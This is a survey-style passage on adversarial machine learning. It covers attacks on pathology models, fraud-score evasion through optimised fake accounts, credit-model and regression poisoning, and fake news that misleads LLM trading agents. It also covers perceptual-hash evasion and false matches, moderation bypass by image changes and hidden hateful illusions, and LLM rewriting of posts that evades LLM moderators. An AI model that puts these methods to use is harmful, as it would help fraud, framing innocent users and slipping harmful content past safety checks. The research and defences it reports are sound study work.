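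### Filters, detectors and adversarial training

Blurring an image removes fine detail, including most of the noise. When Wang and colleagues blurred the altered patches, the classifiers recovered much of their accuracy. The researchers reject this defence because pathologists need the lost detail, but software could blur only the copy that the model reads and show the pathologist the original. More seriously, when the researchers included the blurring filter in the optimisation, the new pattern survived the blurring and again caused large drops in accuracy in all seven models.

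Robustness tokens, a defence some of Pulfer's team had designed in 2024, add a few learned inputs to a fixed model. They hardly affected accuracy on clean images, but they raised UNI2-h's accuracy under attack only from 12.3% to 14.4% and lowered Prov-GigaPath's from 48.7% to 9.96%.

Wang and colleagues had more success with detectors. They trained a small network to recognise altered patches, and it caught 99.66% of them while wrongly flagging 1.31% of clean ones. A larger version caught 99.78% and wrongly flagged 0.48%. A slide with a billion pixels yields about 20,000 patches, so the small detector would flag about 260 patches on a clean slide. A hospital would therefore have to raise the alarm only when a large share of the patches looked suspicious, and an attacker who altered just the tumour might stay below that limit. The researchers do not report testing a pattern also optimised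 to evade the detector, although they defeated the filter that way.

They propose scanning the glass slide again after an alarm. If the new image is clean, someone probably altered the digital file. If it also triggers the alarm, scanning a slide known to be clean can show whether the problem is in the scanner or the patient's slide.

Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, compared detectors with adversarial training, which includes altered images in the training data. Their models judged whether lung scans, mammograms and brain scans showed a malignant tumour. The attack used an ε of 0.004, or about one brightness level, and half of the test images were altered:

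| Images | Clean images, no defence | Mixed images, no defence | Detector | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 75.4% | 50.6% | 75.6% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Mammograms | 76.4% | 50.2% | 76.4% | 66.6% | 70.4% |
| Brain MRI | 92.4% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 87.9% | 80.0% |

Neither defence was consistently better, and combining them helped only on lung scans. The detector's figures leave out the altered images it removed, but clean images it removed by mistake count as errors. Patients whose images it removed would still need a new scan or a doctor's reading. Joel and colleagues also found that detectors were more likely to miss weaker perturbations, which did less damage.

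The cost of adversarial training in ordinary accuracy was modest for Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues. They measured how well a model separated types of cancer on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For a convolutional network, these were the scores:

| Cancer | Clean images, ordinary → adversarial training | Strongest of three attacks, ordinary → adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney | 0.960 → 0.954 | 0.429 → 0.932 |
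| Stomach | 0.782 → 0.754 | 0.000 → 0.595 |

The protection worked well for kidney tumours but poorly for stomach tumours, and the researchers caution that it depends on knowing the type of attack in advance. The strongest of these attacks had an ε of 0.0015, about a fiftieth of the universal pattern's. Resisting changes as large as the universal pattern would probably reduce accuracy more. Wang and colleagues recommend training foundation models on their patterns, but they have not tried it.

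Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues recommended vision transformers for pathology because they withstood attacks far better than convolutional networks, yet the universal pattern misled seven of these transformers. The difference in noise also explains this apparent contradiction. In the 2022 tests, the transformer's advantage nearly disappeared when ε rose to 0.1. At that level, one common attack changed the transformer's answers in 60.9% of cases and the convolutional network's in 64.0%.

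Developers are also trying to make models less sensitive to accidental differences between images. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) retrains ten pathology models, including UNI2-h and Virchow2, to depend less on how each hospital stains and scans its slides. That should make them more reliable in ordinary use, but a model can tolerate such differences and still fail under attack. In the tests by Pulfer and colleagues, DINOv2's classifier kept 95.8% accuracy after heavy image compression but fell to 0% against a perturbation designed to attack it.

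Wang and colleagues rely on the pathologist as a final safeguard. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, also argue that specialists can catch noise attacks fairly easily, because the visible signs of disease remain and contradict the model's answer. They considered changes to the signs themselves more dangerous, and used an image generator to insert or remove cancerous tissue in mammograms. This misled a diagnostic model in 69.1% of the cases it had previously classified correctly. Five breast radiologists recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered images, and two of them became worse at recognising genuine images after studying examples of fakes.

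A pathologist can notice that a model's output contradicts the slide only by examining the slide independently. Some systems are meant to work without that check. According to Finlayson and colleagues, in April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first system that diagnoses from images without a clinician's input.

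## Company accounts, credit scores and loan models under attack

Publicly traded US companies must file annual reports called 10-Ks, and investors, lenders and regulators put the figures into their own models. Because a company supplies its own figures, it can alter a model's input without breaking into any system, much like a healthcare provider that submits an altered scan to an insurer. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this would work if a dishonest company used an optimisation program to choose its false entries. The simulated company aimed to raise its reported earnings and lower its score on a fraud model.

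### Earnings and the M-score

The researchers measured earnings per share:

earnings per share = (net income − preferred dividends) / number of common shares

The fraud model was the M-score, which Messod Beneish developed in the 1990s and analysts still widely use. It multiplies eight accounting ratios by fixed weights and adds up the results. A score of −2.50 suggests a company is unlikely to have manipulated its earnings, while a score above −1.78 suggests it probably has.

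The two goals conflict because the M-score rises when a company reports income that it has not received in cash. Suppose a company has $100 million in sales, $100 million in assets and $4 million in net income, all received in cash, and its customers owe it $10 million. All these figures are the same as last year's. The company now records $4 million in sales that never took place and adds $4 million to what customers owe. Ignoring tax, its earnings double, but three parts of the M-score also rise:

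- Customer debts relative to sales: 0.92 × [(14/104) / (10/100) − 1] = 0.32
- Sales growth: 0.892 × (104/100 − 1) = 0.04
- Income not received in cash: 4.679 × 4/104 = 0.18

Together they add a little over 0.5, enough to move the company from an unremarkable −2.2 to about −1.7.

The company can offset some of this by relabelling its costs. Moving $5 million from cost of goods sold to administrative expenses leaves net income unchanged but raises the reported gross margin. The higher margin lowers the M-score, and so do the higher administrative expenses, because the formula gives them a negative weight. With $60 million in cost of goods sold and $20 million in administrative expenses, the move lowers the score by about 0.09. A program can search for combinations of many such moves.

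### Pursuing both goals at once

Ordinary attacks failed to raise earnings and lower the M-score at the same time. When Raff and colleagues optimised earnings alone, the M-score tended to rise too, and when they optimised the M-score alone, earnings fell. Averaging the two goals did not help, because their values can differ by a factor of up to 1,000 and the larger one dominates the average.

Their own method concentrates on whichever goal is further behind:

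1. The program measures how far each goal has moved since the original accounts, counting improvement as negative.
2. It compresses each change Δ, so that a goal with large numbers does not dominate: d = sign(Δ) × ln(|Δ| + 1).
3. It gives each goal a weight: weight of goal 1 = exp(d₁) / (exp(d₁) + exp(d₂)).
4. It adjusts the accounts to improve the weighted total, then cuts back any change that exceeds the limit.

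If the earnings goal is at −3 and the fraud goal is at +1, their weights are about 2% and 98%, so the next adjustment works almost entirely on the fraud score.

The program could not change entries freely, because the totals in a set of accounts have to agree. With help from two accountants and a lawyer, the researchers allowed only moves that occur in real frauds:

- moving costs between goods, administration and staff, or offsetting a change in the cost of goods with a change in inventory
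- relabelling long-term debt as short-term debt, or the reverse
- inventing a sale and adding the same amount to customer debts
- recording equipment maintenance as the purchase of new equipment, which turns an expense into an asset
- changing depreciation, the estimated loss in value of assets, which depends heavily on judgement

Whenever an entry changed, the program updated every total that depended on it. Each basic entry could change only up to a set limit, which was never higher than 40%. Real frauds have involved changes of over 70%.

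### Results for 402 companies

The data came from 402 US companies with confirmed cases of accounting fraud, and the program altered 979 years of their accounts. An attack succeeded if earnings per share rose and the M-score fell:

| Largest change to any entry | Both goals met | Average change in M-score | Average change in earnings per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49.1% | −8.8% | +32.8% |
| 10% | 61.2% | −11.5% | +43.4% |
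| 20% | 66.0% | −14.0% | +51.5% |
| 40% | 63.8% | −15.5% | +57.6% |

The best of the other methods, which optimised earnings alone, met both goals in at most 13.3% of cases.

In their abstract, Raff and colleagues report that in about half of cases a company could inflate its earnings by 100–200% while reducing its fraud score by 15%. The average increase was smaller, and the percentages are unusual. Because some companies moved from a loss to a profit, the researchers divided each change by the average size of the old and new values:

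relative difference = (new − old) / [(|new| + |old|) / 2]

By this measure, a rise from $1 to $3 counts as 100%, so the headline figure understates the change at some profitable companies. For a profitable company, the average of 57.6% corresponds to an ordinary increase of about 81%. But any move from a loss to a profit counts as 200%, the maximum, even if the profit is one cent, so the highest figures may include companies whose earnings barely changed.

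Any fall in the M-score also counted as success, even if the company stayed above the warning level. A company at −1.50 whose score fell by 15.5% would end at about −1.75 and still look suspicious. The accounts came from companies with a history of fraud, so the success rate might differ for companies that had been honest until then.

The researchers also tried a second fraud model, the S-score. Accounts optimised only for earnings and the M-score improved all three measures in 27% to 37% of cases. Optimising for the S-score as well raised this to as much as 62.7%. The S-score was fairly easy to add because its formula gives net income a large negative weight, so higher earnings tend to lower the score.

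Raff and colleagues consider a 66% success rate low compared with attacks on image models. They attribute this to the small number of ratios, which gives an attacker fewer small changes to combine. Their test left out auditors, journalists and analysts who question executives. An auditor who asks a customer to confirm a debt could discover an invented sale regardless of the M-score.

### Small changes in a loan application

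A perturbation budget has a clearer meaning for an image, where every pixel uses the same scale, than for a loan application, which mixes dollars, dates, percentages and categories. An applicant can overstate an income but cannot change the date on which a credit bureau recorded an old loan. Some fields must also agree with each other. For example, someone who earns $60,000 a year and pays $10,800 of it towards debts has a debt-to-income ratio of 18%. If the stated income rises to $66,000, the ratio must fall to 16.4%, or a simple check will reveal the change.

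Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, applied some of these limits to nearly 400,000 loans from Lending Club, a US platform that connected borrowers with individual lenders. They allowed changes only to fields that an applicant might misstate: income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving credit balance, share of available credit in use, loan purpose and postcode. For the optimised attacks, a mask kept every other field fixed and prevented impossible entries, such as a loan that is 40% for a car. However, a mask does not keep the income and the debt-to-income ratio consistent with each other.

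The budget also allowed larger changes than it seems to. The researchers rescaled each numerical field to run from 0 to 1 and set ε to 0.1, a tenth of the field's range. In the raw data, the highest income is $8.7 million and the median is $64,000, so a tenth of the range would be about $870,000. The researchers removed implausible values first, which may have narrowed the range considerably, but they don't state a limit for income. Even with a limit of $250,000, an applicant could add $25,000 to their income, and a lender who asked for a payslip would probably notice.

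### Credit models under attack

Niewzwaag and colleagues trained a logistic regression (a linear model that outputs a probability), a neural network and a transformer to predict whether a borrower would repay. They tested four attacks. The first was the fast gradient sign method. The second, projected gradient descent, repeats it in smaller steps within the same limit on total change. The third, DeepFool, searches for the smallest change that reverses a decision. The fourth, salt-and-pepper noise, sets some values to their minimum or maximum and requires no knowledge of the model.

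The table shows each model's accuracy, followed by the share of defaults it caught. Projected gradient descent gave almost the same results as the fast gradient sign method. This is expected for a linear model, because the most harmful direction never changes, so repeated steps end in the same place as a single step.

| Model | No attack | Fast gradient sign | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
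| Logistic regression | 82.3% / 75.8% | 80.1% / 65.0% | 78.4% / 56.2% | 79.3% / 73.7% |
| Neural network | 81.5% / 77.3% | 80.0% / 69.8% | 81.0% / 75.1% | 78.6% / 74.8% |
| Transformer | 82.4% / 75.9% | 80.4% / 65.6% | 77.4% / 50.5% | 79.5% / 73.9% |

Missed defaults are a better measure of the damage than the seemingly minor loss of accuracy, because about 80% of the borrowers repaid and a lender who approved everyone would also be right about 80% of the time. The fast gradient sign attack caused logistic regression to miss about 1,330 extra defaults among roughly 62,600 applications. DeepFool caused the transformer to miss about 3,100 extra defaults.

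The researchers then tried adversarial training, replacing a fifth of the training data with altered applications. They measured the result by the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan as safer than a randomly chosen default, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the transformer's scores:

| Altered training data | No attack | Fast gradient sign | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
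|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Mixture | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Training on altered examples helped most against the attack that produced them. Training on examples from the fast gradient sign method gave no protection against salt-and-pepper noise, and vice versa. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced protection. The same pattern appeared with loans from another platform, Prosper.

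The score of 0.980 is suspiciously high, because the model did better under attack than on honest applications. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the model had partly learned to recognise the alteration. The optimised attacks did not change the results for repaid loans, so they evidently altered only the applications of people who later defaulted, which made the alteration a sign of default. In practice, people who repay also exaggerate their incomes, so that sign would be much less useful.

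After training on examples made with the fast gradient sign method, the transformer's accuracy on honest applications rose from 82.4% to 84.6%, but the share of defaults it caught fell from 75.9% to 68.4%. A missed default usually costs a lender more than a wrongly rejected borrower, so a lender could lose more money with the more accurate model.

### Poisoned loan and warfarin data

The models in the attacks on company accounts and loan applications had learned from uncorrupted data. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a category. In the study, separate models predicted interest rates on Lending Club loans, house prices, and patients' doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

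The poisoned records came from a step-by-step search like that of Biggio and colleagues. A program copied some training records at random and moved each copy's answer to the opposite end of its range, so that a low dose became the highest one. It then adjusted the copies to increase the model's error, retraining the model as it went, until the error stopped growing.

In most versions of the attack, the program adjusted the answer in each poisoned record as well as the other fields. Both changes tend to move the record further from the model's line, which pulls the line towards the record. A simpler attack, which needed only rough statistics about the data, generated artificial records and moved their values to the ends of the permitted ranges. It was usually somewhat less effective.

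Poisoning 20% of the training data changed the warfarin doses from one type of linear model by at least 93% for three quarters of patients and by at least 139% for half. For a patient who needed 30 mg a week, an increase of 139% would mean about 72 mg. Poisoning 8% of the data still changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. A doctor who checked the dose would easily notice the worst errors.

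The loan model was harder to damage. Its mean squared error reached 0.038 with 20% poison, on a scale where 1 is the full range of interest rates. This means a typical error of about 19% of the range. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that loan data do not fit a straight line well even without poisoning, so poisoned records stand out less and have less effect.

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, found substantial harm with much less poison and without knowledge of the model. Their attacker takes records from a similar dataset, picks those with the highest or lowest answers, and moves each answer to the other extreme. When such records made up 2% of the warfarin data, the median error of seven models rose from 8.49 to 11.07. The number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one fell by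 about 21%. Each of the dataset's 59 contributors supplied 1.7% of it on average, so a single dishonest contributor could have added that much poison.

### Trimming the training data

Jagielski and colleagues also designed a defence, TRIM, that looks for records the model cannot fit. It needs an estimate of how many records are clean, n:

1. Fit the model to n records chosen at random.
2. Calculate the gap between the predicted and actual answer for every record in the dataset.
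3. Keep the n records with the smallest gaps and fit the model again.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the error stops changing.

TRIM may keep some poisoned records, but only those close to the model's line, where they do little damage. It brought the error to within 1% of the unpoisoned model's error on all three datasets, and took about 0.02 seconds on the house-price and warfarin data. Older methods for handling outliers sometimes increased the error because the poisoned records closely resembled real ones.

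The researchers also proved a limit on the error for the best possible choice of records. With one poisoned record for every five clean ones, the error on at least 80% of the clean records is at most 1.25 times the original model's training loss. The proof does not guarantee that TRIM finds that best choice, although TRIM came close in the experiments.

A real developer would not know how many records were poisoned. Müller and colleagues showed that a wrong estimate weakens TRIM considerably, because TRIM leaves poison in the data if the estimate is too low and discards useful data if it is too high. Their version, iTrim, searches for a suitable estimate and performed better than TRIM on 26 datasets.

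No single method suits every attack. Huber regression, which gives less weight to large errors, more than tripled the error in one of the 2018 house-price tests. In the 2020 warfarin test it withstood the poison almost completely, with an error of 8.46 compared with 8.40 on clean data. The warfarin attack combined ordinary patient details with extreme doses, which produce the kind of large errors that Huber regression is designed to discount.

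### Recent experiments on fraud models

Financial firms often retrain their models on new transactions, so a customer can add to the training data just by using an account. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that exploit this, including wrong labels in fraud data, disguised records in compliance models, and repeated small additions that move the boundary between approved and rejected cases. It also covers federated learning, in which several institutions train one model by exchanging parameter updates instead of customer records. A dishonest participant can send false updates that weaken money-laundering detection, and the others cannot inspect the data behind them.

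*Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports that, in an experiment on insurance claims, poisoning reduced a fraud model's accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5% and the share of frauds it caught (recall) from 88% to 47%. An insurer would probably notice a drop this large before using the model. Part of the drop may also come from the test data, because the accuracy, recall and F1 scores together imply that about 8% of claims were fraudulent in the clean model's test but about 20% in the poisoned model's test.

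A backdoor would be harder to notice, and *CatBack* (2025) studies how to plant one in tabular data by poisoning a very small share of the records. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) uses a fraud check as an example. The clean model flags a transaction for review with a score of 0.87, and the attacker wants a trigger that prevents this. This attacker controls both the training data and the training process, so the scenario fits someone who distributes a tampered model better than a customer who submits false transactions. The researchers trained and tested on examples written by GPT-4o, so the experiment does not show how the backdoor would perform on a bank's own records.

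Zeng and colleagues point out that banks keep their data and systems private, which makes results hard to reproduce, and that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks. Little is therefore known about how often a poisoned record would pass a bank's own checks.

### False news and trading agents

Language models now trade shares for private investors. In 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed. These agents read news before trading, so false reports can distort their trading decisions even if no training data has been poisoned.

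Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested how planted text affected about 10,000 AI decisions on 15 US stocks. Their main agent used the small model GPT-4o-mini, and the attacker could only post text where the agent would read it. Fabricated news changed the agent's decision 62% of the time on average, compared with 14% for text containing new instructions for the agent. Two short false reports worked every time on all 15 stocks. When the researchers kept the claim but removed signs of credibility, such as a named source, the success rate fell from 100% to 0%.

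The 62% success rate includes any change in the number of shares, whether or not the attacker got a particular trade. Success also depended on what the agent had been about to do. A set of fake market indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent had been about to hold a stock, but only 12% when it had been about to buy.

Larger models resisted some kinds of false information but not invented events. These still misled GPT-4o 93% of the time, and GPT-5 did no better. Attacks succeeded 74% of the time when several agents debated, but a hierarchy in which one agent made the final decision cut that rate to 9%. In *TradeTrap* (2025), fake news caused large swings in the holdings of a flexible agent, while an agent with a fixed sequence of steps stayed close to its normal path. The false stories still influenced the second agent's decisions, but its returns remained stable, which the study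 attributes to structural limits on its trading.

Wang and Saxena report that *AutoRedTrader* (2026), which refines false stories using the trading agent's reactions, succeeded in 26.67% of attempts on Bitcoin data. They also describe an experiment in which Rizvani and colleagues lowered a trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points by hiding characters and text in a single day's headlines. Cutting an agent off from the news would prevent these attacks but could also lower its returns. In *TradeTrap*'s one-month test, genuine news raised the flexible agent's return from 7.81% to 11.59%.

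### Evidence of real attacks

There seems to be no publicly documented case of anyone poisoning the training data of a financial model in use. Hershkovitz lists possible harms, such as biased credit scores and fraud models that let illegal payments through, but names no incident. None of the memorandum's four "real-world" cases comes from finance, and one is the warfarin experiment, which used only research data.

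The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that no one has tried one. Banks have little reason to publicise such an attack, and Hershkovitz argues that its effects would look like a change in economic conditions. A lender whose model began approving more bad loans might blame a recession.

Ordinary deception that misleads financial models is well documented. The 402 companies in the accounting study had falsified their reports without using an optimisation program. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 share index lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. False company reports and false news can mislead both people and models, but they do not change a model's parameters.

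The distinction becomes less clear when a lender or insurer retrains its model. An undetected fraud may enter the new training data labelled as honest and make similar frauds harder to catch. This is not data poisoning in the strict sense, because the fraudster wanted money and did not intend to change the model. The institution would still have to find the record, correct its label and retrain the model.

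## Image and text changes that content moderation systems miss

People who post banned material want an automated check to accept what they submit, much like a company that falsifies its accounts. Large platforms receive too many posts for people to examine them all, so they combine several kinds of check:

- Hash matching compares an upload with a list of images that reviewers have already banned.
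- Trained classifiers score an image or text for categories such as nudity or violence, and the platform blocks anything above a threshold.
- General models that read images and text receive the post with a question or a written policy, and answer whether it breaks the rules.
- Human reviewers handle uncertain cases, appeals and reports from other users.

A small change can move an image's hash too far from the stored one to match, push a classifier's score below the threshold, or make a general model miss part of a picture. A person can usually still recognise the content, but reviewers see only the posts that software or other users flag.

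### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash, unlike a cryptographic one, stays similar when someone compresses or resizes a picture, so a platform can use it to recognise copies. Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ calculate it with fixed formulas, while newer systems use a neural network. In 2021 Apple announced one of these, NeuralHash, to find known child sexual abuse images among photos that users upload to iCloud. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe how it works:

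1. The program resizes the image to 360 by 360 pixels.
2. A neural network converts it into an embedding of 128 numbers.
3. The program multiplies the embedding by a fixed matrix, which gives 96 numbers.
4. Each positive number becomes a 1 and each negative number a 0. These 96 bits are the hash.

The distance between two images is the share of bits that differ:

distance = number of differing bits / 96

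A bit is easiest to flip when its number is close to zero. If one of the 96 numbers is 0.01, a tiny change to the picture can turn it into −0.01 and flip the bit.

Struppek and colleagues used the network's parameters to compute changes to 10,000 images, and flipped at least one bit of every image's hash. One flipped bit avoids a match only if the system requires the hashes to be identical, but they could also flip more than half the bits of every hash while the pictures still looked much the same. Ordinary edits, which require no knowledge of the network, changed from 1% to 37% of the bits.

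Apple intended to run NeuralHash on users' devices, where an attacker could extract the network. Hiding the network's parameters makes evasion considerably harder. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight hashes that use neural networks, including NeuralHash. Attackers who knew everything about a hash evaded it 98.6% of the time on average, compared with 20.6% for attackers without access to its parameters.

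Their two-part defence lowered these rates to 11.8% and 1.3%. When comparing two images, the platform adds random noise to both, repeats the comparison many times and takes the majority result. It also slightly alters each image before publishing it, so that later copies are harder to disguise. This second part could protect a photographer's new work, but it cannot help with abuse images already in circulation. With the noise alone, the rates were 43.8% and 18.0%.

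One of the eight hashes also matched every pair of unrelated images in the test. Such a hash is useless even if nobody can evade it, so evasion rates mean little without false-match rates.

### Harmless images altered to match banned ones

An attacker can also cause false matches. Struppek and colleagues used the hashes of 20,580 dog photos as a stand-in for Apple's database. For each of 10,000 unrelated pictures, they picked the closest of these hashes and adjusted the picture's pixels until all 96 bits matched. This worked for 90.8% of the pictures. Many of the changes were hard to see, but some left conspicuous patches of colour. Matching one particular hash would probably be harder than matching the closest of 20,580.

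Apple encrypted its database, but someone who already possessed banned images could compute their hashes. That person could then alter harmless pictures to match those hashes and send them to other people, whose accounts the system would flag. Struppek and colleagues also describe how a government could alter a picture popular with its opponents and use the matches to identify whoever saved it.

A person wrongly flagged could lose their account, photos and messages, or be investigated for a serious crime. A reviewer who opened the picture before the platform acted would see that it was harmless and could prevent this, but a flood of false matches could overwhelm the reviewers. These harms are hypothetical, and the study documents no victim. It tested the network and matrix taken from a Mac, not Apple's whole scanning system, and Apple later dropped the plan.

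False matches can also occur by accident. *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (Bhatia and Meng, 2022) cites the 2021 discovery that ImageNet, a large public collection of photos, contains different pictures with the same NeuralHash. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) reports that an earlier evaluation found neither of two older systems, PhotoDNA and PDQ, withstood attempts to evade or force a match.

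### Simple changes against three commercial services

Hash matching finds only known images, so platforms use classifiers for new ones. Many buy access to a commercial service instead of building their own. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, July 2026) tested three such services: Amazon Rekognition, Google Cloud SafeSearch and OpenAI's omni-moderation. The tests used seven simple image changes: two kinds of blur, two kinds of random noise, and three colour changes (greyscale, inverted colours and swapped colour channels). None required knowledge of the service's model.

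All three services received the same 1,000 pornographic images. The researchers counted a change as successful if a service flagged the original but passed the altered version. Inverting the colours, for example, got 423 of the 962 images that Amazon had flagged past its filter, a success rate of 44%. Converted from rates into numbers of images, the results look like this:

| Change | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
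|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged before any change | 962 | 985 | 912 |
| Still flagged in greyscale | 945 | 974 | 874 |
| Still flagged with swapped colour channels | 932 | 977 | 900 |
| Still flagged with inverted colours | 539 | 923 | 838 |
| Still flagged with black and white specks | 524 | 673 | 635 |

The colour changes are fixed, but an attacker can make noise as strong as they like, and enough of it would make any picture unrecognisable. For the last row, the researchers therefore used the strongest noise that kept each image's structural similarity to the original above 0.6, where 1 means identical.

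Alecci and colleagues state that people can still recognise the altered images, but they did not test this with viewers. The claim is easy to accept for greyscale pictures but less certain for heavy noise, because a similarity score does not measure what a person can make out. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They covered everyday photos with geometric patterns, and six people still identified more than 93% of them correctly at every pattern strength, while several models often did much worse even at the weakest. The task involved only ten easily distinguished kinds of object.

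The threshold also affects the results. The researchers counted a Google result as unsafe only if the service rated a category "likely" or "very likely". A platform could act on lower ratings and catch more altered images, but it would also block more harmless ones.

OpenAI's service did worse on two other collections. Inverting the colours got 21.5% of flagged images past it in a set of memes and 34.7% in UnsafeBench, compared with 8.1% of the pornographic images. UnsafeBench covers sexual content, violence and self-harm, and self-harm was the most vulnerable of these three categories. One possible reason for the difference between collections is that the pornographic images were more clear-cut. If the threshold is 0.5, lowering every score by 0.1 would clear an image at 0.55 but not one at 0.95.

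The meme result is weak evidence about hate detection, because OpenAI's hate category covers only text, according to its documentation. The service flagged only 11.5% of the memes to begin with, probably mostly for violence or sexual content.

Alecci and colleagues conclude that switching to services built on foundation models does not by itself make moderation secure. Their results support this for OpenAI's service, which is built on GPT-4o. The results cannot show whether such services are better or worse than older ones, because Amazon and Google do not disclose enough about their systems.

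Larger models may help somewhat. Across 36 models that classify everyday photos, Zimmerli and colleagues fitted this relation between the number of training images and the average attack success rate, in per cent:

attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images)

By this formula, increasing the number of training images from 1.2 million to 22 billion lowers the rate only from about 36% to 23%. Part of that drop may be due to model size, since the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. In a separate fit, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a 13.4 percentage point drop in the rate.

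### Hateful messages in optical illusions

Image generators can hide a word or symbol in an ordinary scene by arranging buildings or people to form it. The hidden word or symbol is easier to see from a distance. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that people have already spread antisemitic and neo-Nazi images of this kind online.

The researchers combined 62 hateful messages (23 slurs or slang terms and 39 pictures of symbols) with 30 harmless scenes. Three members of the team examined the 1,860 resulting images and found the full message in 1,571. They saw it immediately in 1,031 images and only after blurring or shrinking the picture in the other 540. They knew which messages to look for, so an ordinary reviewer would probably miss more.

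They then tested six classifiers and nine general models on the illusions and on plain images of the same messages. The table gives the share that seven of these systems flagged:

| System | Hate speech, plain → hidden | Hate symbols, plain → hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Q16, an open classifier | 69.6% → 20.9% | 84.6% → 24.5% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 65.2% → 3.3% | 23.1% → 3.6% |
| Microsoft's multimodal service | 21.7% → 0.2% | 43.6% → 0.2% |
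| Google SafeSearch | 0.0% → 1.0% | 15.4% → 1.8% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 4.3% → 0.8% | 2.6% → 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% → 2.3% | 100% → 3.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% → 3.0% | 89.7% → 4.3% |

GPT-4o flagged all the plain messages, so hiding the messages must account for its failure on the illusions. OpenAI's moderation service flagged only one of the 23 plain slurs and one of the 39 plain symbols. It does not check images for hate, so its low score on the illusions does not show that the disguise worked. SafeSearch has no hate category either. A platform that relied on either service would miss most hateful images even if nobody disguised them.

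Every image in the test was hateful, so a system that flagged everything would have scored 100% on what Qu and colleagues call accuracy. Q16's highest score therefore does not prove that it is the best at separating hateful images from harmless ones.

GPT-4o flagged about 5% of the illusions in which people immediately saw hate speech, and Q16 flagged 23%, so subtlety explains only part of the failure. When the hidden message was a single digit, the best general model identified fewer than 10% of the digits. The problem is therefore in detecting the pattern rather than judging whether it is hateful.

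Many of these systems use CLIP's image encoder. The researchers found that it gave similar embeddings to illusions that showed the same scene, even when their messages differed. The captions in CLIP's training data usually describe only the most obvious content.

Blurring an illusion and then increasing its contrast makes the large pattern stand out. After this treatment, GPT-4o flagged 70% of the hateful illusions, up from 3%, and Q16 flagged 82%, up from 21%. These figures cover only hateful images, so they don't show how many harmless ones the systems would flag after the same treatment. A version of CLIP retrained on about 2,400 hateful and harmless illusions correctly classified 93.8% of the others in the same collection. It might do worse on symbols that the collection doesn't include.

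The tests on the commercial services showed that blurring an image can also hide pornography from a classifier. A platform would therefore need to check both the original and the blurred copy, which takes more computation and creates more chances for a false alarm.

### Reworded text

People also reword messages that a filter has blocked. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) measures how well language models cope with this. It starts with 5,002 real posts from Chinese platforms that escaped moderation until other users reported them. Each contained abuse, pornography, spam, gambling or fraud, or advertising that lured users elsewhere.

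A language model rewrote the posts using techniques people commonly use, such as wordplay and coded expressions. A second model acted as moderator, and its decisions and reasons guided the next attempt. The process ran for 12 rounds. A rewrite counted as a success only if it passed the moderator and an automatic judge found its harmful meaning still recognisable.

| Moderator | Missed before rewriting | Missed after 12 rounds |
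|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average of seven models | 38.4% | 80.3% |

Most of the increase came in the early rounds. The researchers attribute it to the models' difficulty in understanding indirectly expressed meaning. Training three smaller models on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform hardly helped. Rewrites developed against one leading model also worked on another about half the time, so they did not exploit only one model's quirks.

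The 38.4% miss rate comes only from posts that had already got past a filter, so it is not a normal miss rate. The 80.3% figure depends heavily on which model did the rewriting. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rewriting model the researchers usually used succeeded 73.0% of the time, a smaller open model 39.9%, and GPT-5.5 only 12.3%, mainly because GPT-5.5 refused or produced harmless text.

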